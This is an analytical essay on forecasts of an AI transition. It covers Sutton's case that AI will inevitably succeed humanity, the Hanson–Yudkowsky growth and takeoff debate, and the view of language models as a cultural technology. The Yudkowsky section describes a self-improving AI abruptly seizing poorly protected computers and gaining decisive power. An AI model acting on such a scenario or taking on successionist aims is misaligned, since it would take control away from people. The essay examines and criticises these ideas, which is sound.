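Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He divides the history of the universe into four ages: particles, stars, replicators and design. He presented this scheme in talks such as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Sutton, 2025) and defended it in *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the interview, he described dust giving rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life now to designed things.

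Replicators make copies without anyone understanding how they work. Two parents can have an intelligent child without knowing anything about the brain. The designer of a bridge knows why each beam is there and can change it. Sutton thinks people are starting to design intelligence with this kind of understanding, and that designed intelligences will design others, until copying no longer matters much. This is his main difference from writers who expect AI to evolve by natural selection.

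People have designed things since the first stone tools, so the new feature must be designed things that can themselves design. Today's AI fits that description awkwardly. Engineers choose how a model learns, but the learning sets its billions of weights, and companies copy those weights exactly without knowing in detail how they produce an answer. Patel speaks of "entities we don't fully understand". By Sutton's own definition, such models have much in common with replicators. He could reply that understanding will come. *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS News report of a talk in Singapore, says he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, which would mean that the age of design has hardly begun.

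Like Kurzweil, Sutton does not give culture its own age, so human institutions such as parliaments fall under replicators, along with bacteria and wolves. He also uses different criteria to separate the ages, since particles and stars differ in what they are, while replicators and designed things differ in how they come to exist. A historian could just as well put chemistry between stars and life, or writing between life and AI. The four ages are a way of telling the history of the universe, and they would give no grounds for expecting a fifth.

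### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton does not in fact rest his prediction on the four ages. By succession he means that AI, or humans whom AI has enhanced, will take over from ordinary people as the most powerful beings. He told Patel that this follows from four claims:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
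3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is weaker than it looks, because countries can agree on a particular ban without agreeing about how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. AI is harder to control, but only in degree, because it could bring its owners far more money and military strength than refrigerant gases did.

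The last claim is also open to doubt. Professors do not usually rule over generals, and a chess program that beats every grandmaster owns no property. Intelligence brings power to those who can act for themselves, and at least for now, people decide which AI systems may hold money or sign contracts. Sutton can answer that competition will push people to hand over more and more of those decisions. This seems plausible to me, but the outcome would then depend on many human choices, so "inevitable" is too strong a word.

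### "Next" and "better"

The summary of Sutton's *The future of AI* (2026), a talk in Los Angeles, calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says that people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In Singapore he called the result an "unalloyed good". But the fact that something will happen is no reason to welcome it, since harmful events such as epidemics can also be predicted correctly.

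The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had defended Darwin's theory for more than thirty years, made the general objection in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries thought that evolution showed people how to behave. Huxley replied that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution may explain how our good and bad tendencies arose, he argued, but it gives no reason to prefer the good ones. He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. In his view, moral progress meant resisting the way nature works.

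One of the lists behind Kurzweil's chart supports the same point. The Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer added two future milestones to the list he gave Modis. In the first, human activities devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear while evolution continues. Both would be "next" in the sense the chart uses. Kurzweil himself calls the Singularity neither utopian nor dystopian, and says it will strengthen people's destructive impulses as well as their creative ones.

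Sutton asks his listeners to set aside their human perspective and take "the point of view of the universe". But the universe has no preferences, so somebody has to decide that a world of designed minds is better than one of people. If the reason is that more intelligence is always better, that is a moral claim and needs its own argument.

### Sutton's other reasons

Some of Sutton's reasons for optimism don't depend on dividing the history of the universe into ages. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligence would be a great success in that effort. This is a good reason to value the knowledge, but someone could want to understand intelligence without wanting to hand power to the AI that gets built.

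He also says we can choose whether to think of AI as our offspring, whose achievements we would celebrate, or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human, and anyone who knew that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about leaving the world to them. Our choice of label does not change what the successors are like, which is what matters.

Sutton is open to change partly because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and most people have no say over who controls nuclear weapons. Patel pointed out that a Russian who hated the tsar still had reason to ask what would replace him before supporting a revolution. Sutton also overlooks what people do control. Many people with no influence over nuclear weapons can still choose their work, raise their children and vote, and they could lose all of that under a ruler that had no use for them.

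Sutton's most persuasive reason is humility about the long-term future. Any group that tries to decide it will clash with others who want a different one, so he would rather people focused on their own goals and families. Patel compared this with bringing up children. Good parents don't decide that their daughter must run a particular company, but they do try to make her honest, and he wanted the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said parents can still give their children a good education. By the end, they agreed more than their starting points suggest, and Sutton added that change should be voluntary.

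That condition is hard to reconcile with his first argument. If no one can stop succession, it is not voluntary for people who object to it. Sutton could say that each person might choose whether to accept enhancement, but his fourth claim implies that those who refuse would lose resources and power to those who accept.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that such views attract people because they are comforting. The belief that AI may end human control of the world is painful, especially for people who build AI, and it hurts less if they see that outcome as noble or unavoidable. He may be right about some supporters of these views. But people can hold a true belief because it comforts them, so his explanation does not refute Sutton or weaken his case for humility.

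## Hanson and Yudkowsky: forecasting from past changes in growth

Kurzweil's chart depended on which events its makers thought important. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, avoided that choice by looking at a single quantity, the size of the world economy, and how long it took to double at different times in the past. He concluded that a much faster kind of growth may begin within about a century. In 2008 he debated this online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also expected a great acceleration but thought economic history was a poor guide to it.

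### Three speeds of growth

The argument comes from Hanson's working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Because there are no records of ancient world output, Hanson used a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so output rose roughly in line with population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points.

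He then modelled the economy as several exponentials, each of which doubles in a fixed time. A faster one can start very small and still overtake the others. Suppose someone has £1,000 in an account that doubles every 50 years and £1 in an account that doubles every 5. After 50 years the accounts hold £2,000 and £1,024, and after 60 years about £2,300 and £4,096. The total grows slowly for decades, then nearly as fast as the second account.

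Money in two accounts simply adds up, but parts of an economy can compete or help each other. Hanson therefore combined an old economy $x$ and a new one $y$ with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

When $a = 1$ this is ordinary addition. The switch is sharper when $a$ is larger and very gradual when $a$ is close to zero. For farming the best fit was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters wanted the same land. For industry it was 0.094, which also makes sense because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories in turn improved farming.

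| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

The average error was 1.7 per cent. A single smooth curve that rises to infinity had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

Hanson's simplest explanation of why faster growth did not start earlier is that a growth mode may need an economy of a certain size or density. He suspected that the key to industry was a network of specialists who shared knowledge, which a sparse economy could not support. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double.

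### From fifteen years to eight weeks

The 6.3 years in the table is the speed that Hanson's model gives industry once it has fully taken over. The actual economy of the 1990s doubled about every 15 years. If the next mode sped that up a hundredfold, the new doubling time would be

$$\frac{15 \times 52}{100} \approx 8 \text{ weeks}$$

The result depends heavily on the ratio:

| Assumed speed-up | Doubling time | Growth of the economy in one year |
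|---|---|---|
| 4 times | just under 4 years | 20 per cent |
| 10 times | 18 months | 60 per cent |
| 60 times | 3 months | 16-fold |
| 100 times | 8 weeks | 100-fold |
| 250 times | 3 weeks | 100,000-fold |

Hanson's forecasts moved almost as much. In an online post of June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The model in the working paper gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the 2008 blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?*, he described past eras as 60 to 250 times as fast as their predecessors. The ends of that range match his two transitions, with the industrial revolution at the low end, since 909 years divided by 15 is about 60. The industrial revolution becomes a 145-fold change if one uses the speed the model predicted the economy would reach instead of the speed it had reached.

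The difficulty is clearer in a rival model from the same paper, which is a sum of four exponentials and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. Its extra mode begins around 1730 and splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps. If the next step resembled one of those, the economy would double every year or every four years. If it resembled the start of farming, the economy would double in under three weeks.

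Whichever model is used, the forecast rests on only two changes in the growth of output, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson adds a comparison with the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, but he grants that brain size is not output. A forecaster in 1700 would have had only the first change to work from. Applying its 250-fold speed-up to farming would have given a doubling time of under four years, about a quarter of the actual doubling time under industry by the 1990s.

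Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-part sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output grew 37-fold. This is a fair test of how well the models follow a change already under way, but it does not test whether they can foresee a new one. The preferred model has also done badly since. If industry had drawn level with the older economy in 2020, output should by then have been growing at 5 to 6 per cent a year, but it has grown at about 3 per cent.

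The predicted date is even vaguer. Depending on what Hanson assumed to be similar across modes, his estimates for the next change were 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it would be dead before anyone could check. Hanson wrote in a later version of the paper that his results only "weakly" suggest a new mode.

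### How far to trust the early figures

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned the use of such long series in Garfinkel (2020), *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*. He was mainly criticizing a different reading of the same history, in which growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets larger, but his doubts about the early figures apply to Hanson too. De Long took his early populations from the economist Michael Kremer, who took most of his from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The historian Angus Maddison, whose series is the main alternative, also relied on that atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Because the two series share a source, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. De Long also inferred his income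 figures from population growth, so they are not independent of the population estimates.

However, even a tenfold error in the number of early humans changes Hanson's ratio between farming and hunting growth by less than a factor of two. Suppose the population rose from 10,000 in 2 million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC. That is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. If the starting population was really 100,000, the doubling time becomes about 370,000 years, and if it was 1,000, about 170,000. The farming population would then have grown roughly 400 or 180 times as fast as the hunting population, instead of 250 times.

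The shape of early growth is much less certain, because two figures from before 10,000 BC are too few to tell steady growth from a series of booms and crashes. The geneticists and anthropologists who produced those figures wrote only that they could not reject exponential growth, which is much weaker than finding that growth was exponential.

David Roodman, who had fitted his own curve to the history of output for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered Garfinkel on behalf of smooth acceleration. His model is

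$$g = s\,y^B$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $y$ is the size of the economy and $s$ is a constant. If $B = 0$, growth is exponential. If $B = 1$, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Garfinkel tested and rejected $B = 1$. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that any value above zero is enough for acceleration, and he estimated about 0.55 since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of the economy would then raise its growth rate by nearly half. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern.

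A feedback loop can explain the smooth curve. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output feeds more people. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with this loop. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could do researchers' work might restore it, because a richer economy could run more of them. This is a better reason to expect faster growth than the spacing of earlier changes, because it includes a cause, but it applies only if AI can replace nearly all the people in the loop.

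Taken literally, the smooth curve gives an impossible result. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used such a curve to calculate that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years.

### Yudkowsky's series

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he set out a history of what he calls optimisation, the ability to hit a small target among a vast number of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce a vehicle, so a process that reliably produces vehicles is optimising.

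For the first nine billion years or so, nothing did this. A star that burned longer did not make the next star more likely to burn long. Then a molecule began to copy itself, and natural selection started. Selection could produce a cat, but a complex new design took millions of years. Human brains can design a machine with a hundred interlocking parts in an afternoon, and language lets them build on one another's work.

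For Yudkowsky, the next step is an AI that improves its own design. He distinguishes the designer from the things it designs. Evolution produced wolves and beavers, but they did not change how evolution works. Sex and the cell were rare exceptions that did. People have invented science and writing, but they have not rebuilt the brain, and the first farmers had the same brain regions as we do. Because the designer hardly changed, progress within each era followed a steady pattern. If an AI could rewrite itself, the designer would no longer be fixed.

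He compares the change to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the labourer moves at a constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed rises in proportion to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. In his view, a trend that depends on human engineers, such as the improvement of computer chips, is no guide to what happens when the engineers think a million times faster.

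Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's ranking of innovations ought to show up in history, and mostly doesn't. If changes to the designer matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three changes look similar in size. Writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Yudkowsky replied that population is a bad measure of design. A new type of wolf that hunted 20 per cent better but used 10 per cent more energy could replace the old type while the number of wolves fell. This defence is reasonable, but it rules out most of the evidence that could have confirmed his theory. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect the theory to.

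### Why abrupt, and why in one place

Yudkowsky expected the last step to take weeks or hours rather than decades. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average, the reaction dies out, but if it releases 1.0006, the reaction grows until something stops it. Similarly, he thought an AI slightly too weak to improve itself would stall, while a slightly stronger one would improve rapidly. The stronger AI might also find many unused resources, such as badly protected computers on the internet, and acquire them all at once.

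One objection is that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes a year. If each later round takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. If each takes 25 per cent longer, the tenth alone takes more than seven years. Yudkowsky's evidence for the first case is that evolution applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors and did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. But this shows only that gains did not become too hard to find on the way to human brains. It is little evidence about gains beyond that point, or in a different kind of machine.

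Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to be local because a system that improves itself keeps the benefit, and differently designed systems may be unable to use its improvements. He cited the first self-copying molecule as a precedent. All known life descends from that molecule, and its ability to copy itself did not spread to the surrounding rocks.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools, which would then speed up the building of more tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that a tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users, not a few brilliant ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", since a mouse does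 not improve its inventor's brain. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

### Shared know-how or a better brain

This came from a disagreement about why humans came to dominate other animals. Hanson credits know-how that people share and accumulate. He thinks farming began when people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He admired Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because Lenat believed that AI learned slowly mainly for lack of knowledge. Hanson also compared minds with cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, yet nobody has a theory for designing a far better city from scratch, since cities work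 well because people got countless details right over time.

Yudkowsky credited the brain for the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share most of our DNA, but nobody can explain to one that Paris is the capital of France, and telling it to test its ideas by experiment would achieve nothing. He thought Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, contained almost no real knowledge, only labels that meant something to the people who typed them.

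Hanson and Yudkowsky are each right about a different period. Chimpanzees cannot use human know-how, so brains must have mattered at the start. But human brains have changed little since the first farmers, while output has grown enormously, so know-how must explain most of the growth Hanson measured. That record cannot show what would happen if brains became easy to improve, because this has not happened since farming began.

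If Hanson is right, gains from AI should spread because information leaks. Rivals copy products, workers change firms, and shared standards let one company use another's ideas. He noted that the first life wiped out every rival form, whereas farming and industry left many winners. A superintelligence would then be more like a fast-growing economy of many specialised systems that trade with one another than a single machine. Such an economy would fit the idea that the next level is a larger whole made of people, institutions and machines. But it would not necessarily be good for people, since farmers displaced hunters even though farming spread widely.

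If Yudkowsky is right, one system could pull so far ahead that nobody else's plans would matter much. The goals its makers gave it would then determine the outcome, which is why he worked on how to build an AI with good goals. Such a system would have learned from a culture and then stopped depending on it, so it would not be a level above culture in the sense of being made of societies.

### Which past cases count

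A forecast from past cases needs a list of cases that resemble the new one, called a reference class. Hanson chose past changes that sped up growth. Yudkowsky objected that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one class nearly settles the argument in advance. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he called the resulting dispute "reference class tennis". Another writer had put belief in an AI takeoff into the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true.

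Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. An index of 100 that gains 2 a year goes to 102, 104 and 106, so its percentage growth slowly falls. The yearly amount itself rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which gives another list of past changes in growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods.

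| List of past changes | What it suggests about the next one |
|---|---|
| Hunting, farming, industry | Output doubles in weeks |
| The same, with industry in two steps | Output doubles in anything from under three weeks to four years |
| No separate steps, only smooth acceleration | Growth without limit by a date such as 2052 |
| Productivity steps of 1650, 1830 and 1930 | Larger yearly gains, but nothing like a hundredfold speed-up |
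| Natural selection, then brains | An abrupt change of unknown size |
| Predictions of a new world | Nothing happens |

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never rested his whole case on one projection, and that the issue is how well tested one's concepts are. Economists have applied theirs to many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. This is a good reason to start with Hanson's list, but a weaker reason to trust the hundredfold figure, since the economists' concepts also produced Philippon's list. Hanson himself put the chance that his series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* concludes more modestly from the same history that, because growth has risen greatly before, 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another rise.

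### What faster AI research would have to show

The causes that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about are easier to study than the lists. If AI helps to build better AI, researchers can measure how much faster the work goes. The amount of work that AI does is a poor guide to this, because people still have to do the rest. If AI does a share $f$ of the work in no time at all, and the remainder takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

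$$\frac{1}{1 - f}$$

If AI did half the work, the pace would double. If it did 90 per cent, the pace would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it would be a hundred times as fast. The last few tasks, such as waiting for an experiment to finish or choosing which one to run, would therefore matter more to the pace than all the code AI had already written.

Yudkowsky's chain reaction requires each generation of AI to shorten the time needed to produce the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. A large one-off speed-up would not be enough. A chain reaction could be local, in which case the leading developer would move further ahead of its rivals with every generation. But if Hanson is right about leaks, the whole field would speed up together and the followers would stay close behind.

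## Language models as a cultural technology

Hanson credited most economic growth to shared know-how. Some social scientists see AI as a new way of sharing know-how, which would place AI inside the cultural level and not above it. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans set out this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025).

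A large language model is a statistical model of which words tend to follow which, built from huge quantities of text. Farrell and colleagues argue that it is a way for people to use what others have written, like print and libraries, rather than a new kind of mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

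Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans call large models both a cultural and a social technology. Cultural technologies such as writing, print and internet search give people access to information from others. Social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections also reorganise information into something new, like a price or an election result. Steam power changed society but is neither kind of technology.

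People and animals, by contrast, build models of the world, revise them when the evidence changes and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues think an artificial system could in principle do all this, since brains do. But they do not think adding data and computing power to current designs will be enough, because these designs have no conception of truth and only generate likely text.

AI can be important even if it is a cultural technology rather than an intelligent agent. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, Gopnik says that a kitten is an intelligent agent but probably won't change the world much, whereas print did.

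Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, while intellect is the stock of signs, rules and habits that intelligent people leave behind, such as the alphabet. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned it, but Charlemagne never did. Shalizi thinks large models offer stored intellect, not intelligence.

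### What a price and a language model have in common

The comparison with market prices comes from an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose frost kills half the coffee plants in part of Brazil. Exporters bid more for the remaining beans, and the price rises around the world. A café owner in Leeds sees the higher price, buys fewer beans and adds more kinds of tea to her menu. Thousands of other buyers adjust in their own ways. None of them needs to know about the frost, because the price sums up what matters to them.

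Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord who will not return her deposit. Many people have written such letters, and lawyers and charities have explained the rules. Training compresses the patterns in all that text into the model's weights, so the model can write a letter that suits her case without her needing to know who wrote the text it learned from.

Both summaries lose information. Nobody can infer the frost from the price of coffee alone, since a port strike could also have raised it. Prices also leave out harms that nobody pays for, such as carbon emissions. A language model tends to be more accurate about situations that are common in its training text than about rare ones. The tenant with an ordinary dispute will probably get a good letter, while one with an unusual lease may get an equally fluent letter that cites the wrong rule.

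Prices and language models also change what they summarise. Farmers plant more coffee when the price is high, and people post letters that chatbots wrote, and those letters may end up in the training text of later models.

The choice of summary can favour one group over another. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) uses the example of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. If the top grade could contain up to 2 per cent dirt and the next up to 5 per cent, a merchant could buy 300 bushels with 1 per cent dirt and 100 bushels with 5 per cent, then mix them. The 400 bushels would contain 8 bushels of dirt, or 2 per cent, so all of it would sell as top grade. The merchant would gain, and the farmer who grew the cleanest wheat would get nothing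 extra. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to fight a system that looked merely technical. Farrell and colleagues expect a similar conflict between people who write and companies that own models.

The comparison with markets has limits. Markets can reprice coffee within minutes, while developers update the largest models only at long intervals. A more important difference is that people can give a language model a task and a web browser, which they cannot do with a price. Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they point out that people also talk about markets and nations as if these had intentions. That habit is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the question, because people talk the same way about dogs, which do want things.

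### A fifth rank or a fourth arena

William Benzon, a scholar of literature and cognition, offers a way to ask whether AI is a stage within culture or something beside it. With the computational linguist David Hays, he divided cultural history into four "ranks", each with its own basic means of thought:

| Rank | Means of thought | Approximate beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speech | Between 100,000 and a million years ago |
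| 2 | Writing | 5,000 to 7,000 years ago |
| 3 | Calculation | 700 years ago, after Asian methods reached Europe through the Arabs |
| 4 | Computing | The twentieth century, with roots in the nineteenth |

Benzon also divides the history of the universe into three larger "arenas": matter, life and culture. He asks whether AI is a fifth rank, and so another stage of culture, or a fourth arena, but leaves the question open. He distrusts much of the excitement about AI but thinks machine minds are possible.

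He remarks that a person needs 15 to 20 years to absorb a culture's basic ideas and norms, and that nobody can shorten this much. This suggests a way to separate the two answers. Everything in the first four ranks survives only because people learn it. A merchant in fourteenth-century Florence could multiply 47 by 36 on paper once somebody had taught him the new numerals, and his sons had to learn them in turn. If AI supplies ideas and methods that people learn, use and teach, it is a fifth rank, however much it changes their lives.

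A fourth arena would need a body of knowledge that machines produced, passed on and built upon without any person having to learn it. By the test of information, this would be a new channel. Culture became separate from biology in the same way, because a song can spread without any change in DNA. The new arena could still depend on people for electricity and repairs, just as culture depends on living bodies.

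### Machine culture

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues named part of this idea "machine culture" in 2023. Biologists who study culture look at how new variants arise, how they spread and which ones survive. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Brinkmann and colleagues propose that machines now generate, transmit and select cultural variants. For example, a Go program finds a new opening, a chatbot explains it to a beginner, and a video site's algorithm selects which lessons most players see. Printing presses transmit culture but do not generate or select it.

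How far this takes culture out of human hands depends on which of the three jobs people keep. *Technohybridism*, which is about changes in the meanings of words, treats machines as a source of variation that people and institutions select from. This is still ordinary cultural change, with machines as a new contributor. A chatbot may use a word in a slightly new sense, but the sense becomes standard only if readers, editors and schools accept it.

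*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a laboratory test of whether people can preserve discoveries made by machines. Thirty populations passed strategies from one generation of players to the next. The first generation had eight people in 15 of the populations, and five people and three machine players in the other 15. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. The results are evidence that machine discoveries can spread through human groups and persist in them.

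Groups can preserve strategies that are hard to learn, because each one has several chances to get through. Suppose a learner has a 30 per cent chance of picking up a difficult strategy. With a single learner, the strategy has a 70 per cent chance of dying out at once. With eight learners who try independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.7^8 \approx 0.06$$

or 6 per cent. The study also allows that some discoveries may be too hard for people to preserve at all, so they would have to keep relying on the machines. Those discoveries would be candidates for Benzon's fourth arena, whereas a strategy that people learn and keep has joined human culture like any other.

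### Whether a single model shows emergence

Another argument for treating AI as something new is that large models have emergent abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (weights) was right 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a model with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion.

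In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose the sum has four digits and the model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^4$. Working backwards from the reported scores gives:

| Parameters | Whole answers right | Single digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1 per cent | 32 per cent |
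| 13 billion | 8 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 175 billion | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |

The score for whole answers rises by 7 points and then by 72, while the score for single digits rises by 21 points and then by 42. The 42-point rise took a thirteenfold increase in model size, so there is no sudden leap to explain. Other researchers doubt that every reported jump disappears in this way. The jump in whole answers also matters in practice, because an accountant needs every digit to be right. The dispute is about how abruptly scores improve, which is a different question from whether a model has regularities of its own.

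Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute propose a stricter standard, under which a system shows emergence when a much simpler, higher-level description predicts its behaviour without the details below. Engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its bulk properties without tracking molecules. A glider also meets this standard, since "one cell diagonally every four steps" predicts its path without tracking individual cells. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal quantities that explained its behaviour, so researchers could ignore the billions of weights.

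They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

1. Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. The system changes abruptly from one organisation to another, as water does when it freezes.
3. It forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
4. It finds new basic units for encoding what it deals with, rather like an alphabet.
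5. What it gains from one task helps it with different ones.

Test scores cannot establish most of these because they measure only the model's output. Krakauer and colleagues think that examining the internal workings matters more for AI than for water. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, so any complicated pattern they form must come from their interactions. But training adjusts each of a model's weights separately to fit what people wrote, so complicated output may just reflect the complexity of that writing.

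Krakauer and colleagues' most interesting case is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. However, another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics" rather than one compact model, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves. Krakauer and colleagues do accept that a different type of network had an emergent capability. Its internal features reorganised at the point where its errors peaked before falling again.

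They find the evidence that language models have emergent capabilities provocative but incomplete. They consider emergent intelligence unproven, because they define intelligence as doing "more with less". For example, the inverse-square law covers gravity, light and electric charge in a single formula. A calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, and they suspect that language models resemble a vast collection of such capabilities. Their 2025 assessment reflects a lack of evidence, so better studies of how models work internally could overturn it.

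A single model would not be a level above culture even if it used a few compact concepts to solve many problems. It would then resemble a human brain, and human brains are already part of culture.

### Mathematics that nobody had written

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a hard test for the cultural-technology view, because no text contains the answers. In a 2025 conversation with Gopnik, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, could already prove some new theorems. Gopnik replied that people have also written down how they reach solutions, so a model can learn a pattern of steps and reproduce it in another context. She said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and discovered something nobody around it knew.

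The theorems soon became harder to dismiss. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), on 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It published hundreds of further results on 6 October. On 26 October it announced three more, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how quickly computers can solve certain problems.

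In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's release of 6 October, in which the company claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. OpenAI said that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt. The average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

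These claims need some caution. Forty-two per cent of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid for the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement matches the original problem, and as of 10 October nobody had. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

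But 42 per cent of 372 is about 156 results. If only half of those held up, dozens of theorems would still be new to the literature. "A summary of what people have written" is no longer an adequate description of such a system.

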